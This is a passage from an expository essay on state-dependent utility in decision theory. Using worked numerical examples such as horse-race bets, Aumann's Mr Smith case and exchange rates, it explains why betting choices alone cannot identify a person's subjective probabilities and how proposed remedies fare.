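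The person in the running example gives One a probability of 0.6 and values money by the same square-root function whichever horse wins. A second person thinks each horse has an even chance, but any sum of money has 1.2 times its square-root utility for them if One wins and 0.8 times if Two wins. Perhaps they own Two, and a win for Two would make them rich enough to care less about money from a bet.

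| Option | Value with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, one utility function | Value with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, utilities multiplied by 1.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| £25 if One wins, £9 if Two wins | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.42 |
| £9 if One wins, £25 if Two wins | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38 | 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.38 |
| £100 if One wins | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 |
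| A 60% chance of £100 on the wheel | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.6 |

The two people agree about every act, because 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. They also match the ticket on One to the same chance on the wheel. Comparing a ticket with the wheel cancels out how much someone values £100 only if they value it equally in both states.

The error can be large in ordinary cases. Suppose someone thinks they have a 20% chance of falling ill next year, and money would be worth twice as much to them if they did, because they would have to pay for care. A ticket that pays £100 if they fall ill is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to them, and a sure £100 is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. They therefore value the ticket the same as a one-in-three chance of £100, and a ticket that pays if they stay well the same as a two-in-three chance. These answers add up to 100%, so the interviewer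 sees no sign of a problem and records 33% instead of 20%. For small stakes, de Finetti's prices also give 33%.

In the race, any probability q for One between zero and one fits the choices if we multiply utility by 0.6/q when One wins and by 0.4/(1 − q) when Two wins. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that we could therefore give everyone who obeys Savage's axioms the same probabilities, spread evenly over the states, however differently they choose. We also can't infer a probability of zero, because a state that never affects someone's choices may be one they think impossible or one in which they wouldn't care what they got. The choices imply only that a state has a probability above zero if it affects them and below one if it doesn't.

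We can infer more about tastes from choices. Multiplying u by 1.2 or 0.8 doesn't change the order of the prizes or the relative sizes of the differences between them, so £25 is halfway in utility between nothing and £100 for both people in the table.

### What monotonicity adds

Anscombe and Aumann's theorem without monotonicity has no probabilities in it at all. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Anscombe & Aumann Expected Utility Betting and Insurance* (2018), preferences satisfy order, continuity and independence exactly when there is a separate utility function for each state, v₁ to vₙ, such that the person ranks acts by

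V(f) = Σ vₛ(f(s)), adding up over the states s.

Here vₛ(f(s)) is the expected value of vₛ under the roulette lottery that f pays in state s.

Fishburn's proof uses monotonicity to reduce these functions to a single u with a scale factor b(s) for each state, and it takes the probabilities from the scale factors. But b(s) combines the probability of the state with how much prizes matter to the person in it, so the scale factors give the right probabilities only if prizes matter equally in every state. Monotonicity does not imply this, because a person can rank lotteries the same way in every state while caring much more about the prizes in one state than in another. The probability is therefore unique only among descriptions that use the same utility function in every state.

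Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops his example in four versions. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by having him bet on the result. If she lives, the utility of £x to him is x.

| Mr Smith's reaction if she dies | Utility of £x if she dies | His probability that she dies | What his bets suggest |
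|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent order of likelihood |
| He gives up worldly things | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Nothing matters to him any more | The same for every x | 1/2 | Her death has probability zero |
| He enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | Her death has probability 1/3 |

In the first two versions, the problem can be detected from Mr Smith's bets, because they violate Savage's axioms. Suppose an event has a probability of 10% and can happen only if Mrs Smith lives. The cautious Mr Smith would rather win £100 if this event happens than if she dies, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. If the prize is £9, he prefers the bet on her death, since 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × √9. This violates Savage's fourth axiom, which requires his preference between bets on two events to stay the same whatever the prizes.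 The Mr Smith who gives up worldly things violates the third axiom, because if she dies he would rather have less money than more.

None of the four reactions is irrational. In the last two versions he obeys all of Savage's axioms, and the decision theorist reports a wrong number with nothing to indicate the error.

### Where the alternatives assume it

Savage's third and fourth axioms play roughly the same role as monotonicity and have the same limit. They also depend on which acts we treat as constant. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this with exchange rates in 1990, and Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a simple version. Suppose a euro will buy one pound if the government wins an election and two pounds if it loses. Someone thinks both results equally likely and values money in proportion to the pounds it buys. They are indifferent between £100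 if the government wins and £100 if it loses, so an interviewer who bets in pounds records a probability of 1/2 for a win. They are also indifferent between €100 if the government wins and a one-in-three chance of €100, so an interviewer who bets in euros records 1/3. Both sets of answers satisfy the axioms. A sure £100 is a constant act to the first interviewer, but to the second it is a gamble worth €100 if the government wins and €50 if it loses.

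Savage answered Aumann by describing the prizes more fully, so that "£100 and she has died" and "£100 and she has lived" count as different prizes. The theory would then have to include constant acts such as one that gives Mr Smith £100 and a living wife even if the operation kills her. Baccelli also objects that Savage's reply excludes state-dependent utility by definition instead of allowing for it.

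Ramsey's banknote does not avoid the problem. Someone who is indifferent between winning £100 if the serial number is even and winning £100 if it is odd may think the two equally likely, or may think odd twice as likely but value money half as much when the number is odd. The second attitude would be strange, so the banknote is a sensible choice in practice, but the person's bets cannot rule that attitude out. Even if the value of a prize does not depend on the serial number, it may depend on which horse wins.

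In defining subjective mixtures, Ghirardato and colleagues assume one utility scale, because their formula for a bet applies the same u to both prizes. If an interviewer tested whether £25 is the midpoint of £100 and nothing, the two people in the first table would give the same answers, £64 and £9. The interviewer would get the midpoint right for both, but would then take the utility of £36 as the probability of One and get 0.6 for both.

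Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, in *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, require bets on different events to give the same utility midpoints. This check should detect the cautious Mr Smith, for whom the midpoint between nothing and £100 is £25 if his wife dies and £50 if she lives. It cannot detect the Mr Smith who enjoys everything half as much if she dies, because halving every utility doesn't change the midpoints.

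Gilboa and Samuelson take utility as given, as does Cassese, so the interviewer assumes the utilities before the test begins. Suppose the person values the tickets on One and Two at 0.6 and 0.4. If each winning ticket has a utility of 1, the only probabilities that fit are 0.6 and 0.4. If the winning tickets have utilities of 1.2 and 0.8, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. With either pair of utilities, no package produces a sure loss, and Gilboa and Samuelson's arithmetic works equally well. Cassese writes utility as a function of the consequence alone, so a version with 1.2 and 0.8 would have to treat £100 if One wins and £100 if Two wins as different consequences.

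An employer who sets the scores only partly avoids this problem. The employer can use the same scoring in every state, but an agent who cares more about a good score when One wins will still make One look more likely than they think it is.

### Asking about imaginary chances

The products 0.6 and 0.4 are enough for someone who only wants to predict bets, but Mrs Smith needs the probability itself.

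*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) adds a second set of preferences, which the person would have if the states had certain stated chances, and requires the two sets to be consistent. Suppose an interviewer asks the two people in the first table to imagine that One has a 40% chance of winning. The person who values money at 1.2 times its usual utility if One wins and 0.8 times if Two wins then finds the two tickets equally good, because 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.6 × 0.8. The person with one utility function prefers the ticket on Two. The first person's indifference shows that money is worth one and a half times as much to them if One wins. Since their actual preferences also value the ticket on One at one and a half times the ticket on Two, they must think the horses equally likely to win.

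According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this system does not guarantee a unique probability, because it depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. The difficulty seems to be that a single imaginary ranking cannot show whether the person has adopted the stated chances. Someone who values money equally in both states, but still treats the horses as evenly matched after being told to imagine a 40% chance, would also find the tickets equally good.

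Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, require much more. The person must rank all lotteries whose prizes are pairs such as "£100, and One has won", including lotteries that give One different chances of winning. These preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which put the utilities of all the pairs on one scale. A consistency axiom connects them with the person's actual preferences. If two lotteries differ only in what they pay in one state, the person must rank them in the same order as the matching acts. The resulting probability is unique if, in every state, the person prefers some prize to another. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises the theorem.

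Some of these comparisons are natural. Karni and Schmeidler describe a football fan who must choose between going to the stadium and watching on television. Before hearing the forecast, the fan can say that they will stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10%. Ranking sitting in the stadium in the rain against watching at home while the sun shines is harder, because nobody can choose the weather. Karni and Schmeidler reply that people do choose between different chances of the same state, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land.

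Baccelli does not think this makes the preferences observable. A person never chooses between a bet accompanied by one belief and a bet accompanied by another, because they have only one set of beliefs when they choose. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* Baccelli accepts the method anyway and concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. The method would give the right answer for three of the four Mr Smiths. For the fourth, to whom nothing matters after his wife's death, it would show that his indifference comes from grief and not from certainty that she will live, but it could not find his probability that she will live.

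If hypothetical answers count as evidence, Mrs Smith could simply ask her husband for his opinion. Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, holds that true probabilities make sense only as a primitive notion that people report in words. But with Karni and Schmeidler's method, we can use the axioms to check the answers against each other and against real bets, which we cannot do with a plain statement of opinion.

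### People who can influence the outcome

In 1961 Jacques Drèze found that bettors' actual efforts to influence a result show which result they want. Economists usually try to exclude cases in which a bettor has such influence.

Suppose the person trains both horses and can give either one a 60% chance by favouring it, without any loss to themselves. Money is again worth 1.2 times its usual utility if One wins and 0.8 times if Two wins. If they hold the act that pays £16 if One wins and £36 if Two wins, they have no reason to favour either horse, because the utility of the prize is 0.48 in both states (1.2 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.6). A trainer who valued money equally in both states would favour Two.

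The trainer's valuations of acts contain the same information. When the trainer favours One, the weights on the square-root utilities are 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 for One and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for Two. When the trainer favours Two, both weights are 0.48. An observer who does not know the multipliers can call them k₁ and k₂. Dividing each weight by its multiplier must give probabilities that add up to one, so

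0.72/k₁ + 0.32/k₂ = 1 and 0.48/k₁ + 0.48/k₂ = 1.

The only solution is k₁ = 1.2 and k₂ = 0.8. An ordinary bettor who maximises expected utility supplies only one pair of weights, which gives one equation for two unknowns.

Baccelli proves a general version in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. The probabilities are unique if the person can bring about as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. The proof assumes that exerting influence does not itself lower utility and that the utility of a prize in a given state does not depend on which act the person holds, so it does not cover a trainer who dislikes the extra work.

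Drèze and Aldo Rustichini concluded in 2004 that observers can separate probabilities from state-dependent utilities only when the person can influence the states. Baccelli disagrees, because people who distrust unknown chances also use more than one set of weights. Recall the bettor who values each act at its worst case, with a probability for One between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights for One and Two are 0.4 and 0.6 when One pays more, and 0.6 and 0.4 when Two pays more. The equations are now

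0.4/k₁ + 0.6/k₂ = 1 and 0.6/k₁ + 0.4/k₂ = 1,

and both multipliers must be 1. This bettor's choices imply that money is worth the same to them whichever horse wins, which is more than we can learn from anyone who obeys the independence axiom.

This success is limited because the equations still need the assumption that utility does not depend on the act, and a worst-case bettor's weights may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as beliefs. An observer may also not know which bettors can influence the result. Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that the choices of a bettor who can do so can still fit Savage's framework, so obeying his axioms does not prove that a bettor has no influence.

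### Events that people dislike betting on

People sometimes turn down free money because of the event it depends on. In a 2018 experiment by Carey Morewedge and colleagues, some sports fans turned down a bet that paid $20 if their own team lost and cost nothing if it won. They usually accepted the same bet against another team, even one just as likely to lose. Turning down the bet violates monotonicity, since the bet could not lose them money.

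Brandenburger, Ghirardato and colleagues (2024), in *Event Valence and Subjective Probability*, keep Fishburn's other axioms but replace monotonicity with the weaker condition that two acts are equally good if their prizes are equally good in every state. The value of an act is then still a weighted sum of utilities, with unique weights that add up to one, but a weight may be negative or greater than one.

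Brandenburger and colleagues split each weight into the sum of a probability and a valence, which measures how attractive or unpleasant the event is in itself. Valences add up to zero over all the states. A fan might give their team a 40% chance of losing and attach a valence of −0.5 to a loss. The weight on losing is then −0.1, so the fan refuses a bet that pays if the team loses, and the weight on winning is 1.1. They present valence as a measure of how far an event is from Ramsey's ethical neutrality.

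By de Finetti's standard this fan is easy to exploit, because they would pay $1.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if their team wins. Brandenburger and colleagues answer that the fan also gets some pleasure from backing the team, and that the valence may change after the first bet, so nobody can be sure of exploiting the fan again. Their theory does not explain why fans in the 2018 experiment became more willing to bet against their team as the prize grew.

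The theory does not recover the fan's 40% either, because infinitely many pairs of probability and valence give weights of −0.1 and 1.1. Brandenburger and colleagues choose the pair that makes the valences as small as possible and preserves the ratios between the positive weights. This gives the fan a probability of one for winning and zero for losing, with valences of 0.1 and −0.1. If no weight is negative, the rule sets every valence to zero and treats the weights as probabilities, which gives the usual wrong answer of 1/3 for the Mr Smith who would enjoy everything half as much. For the Mr Smith who would give up worldly things, the weights are 2 on his wife's survival and −1 on her death. The rule makes him certain that she will live, although he gives her a one-in-three chance of dying.
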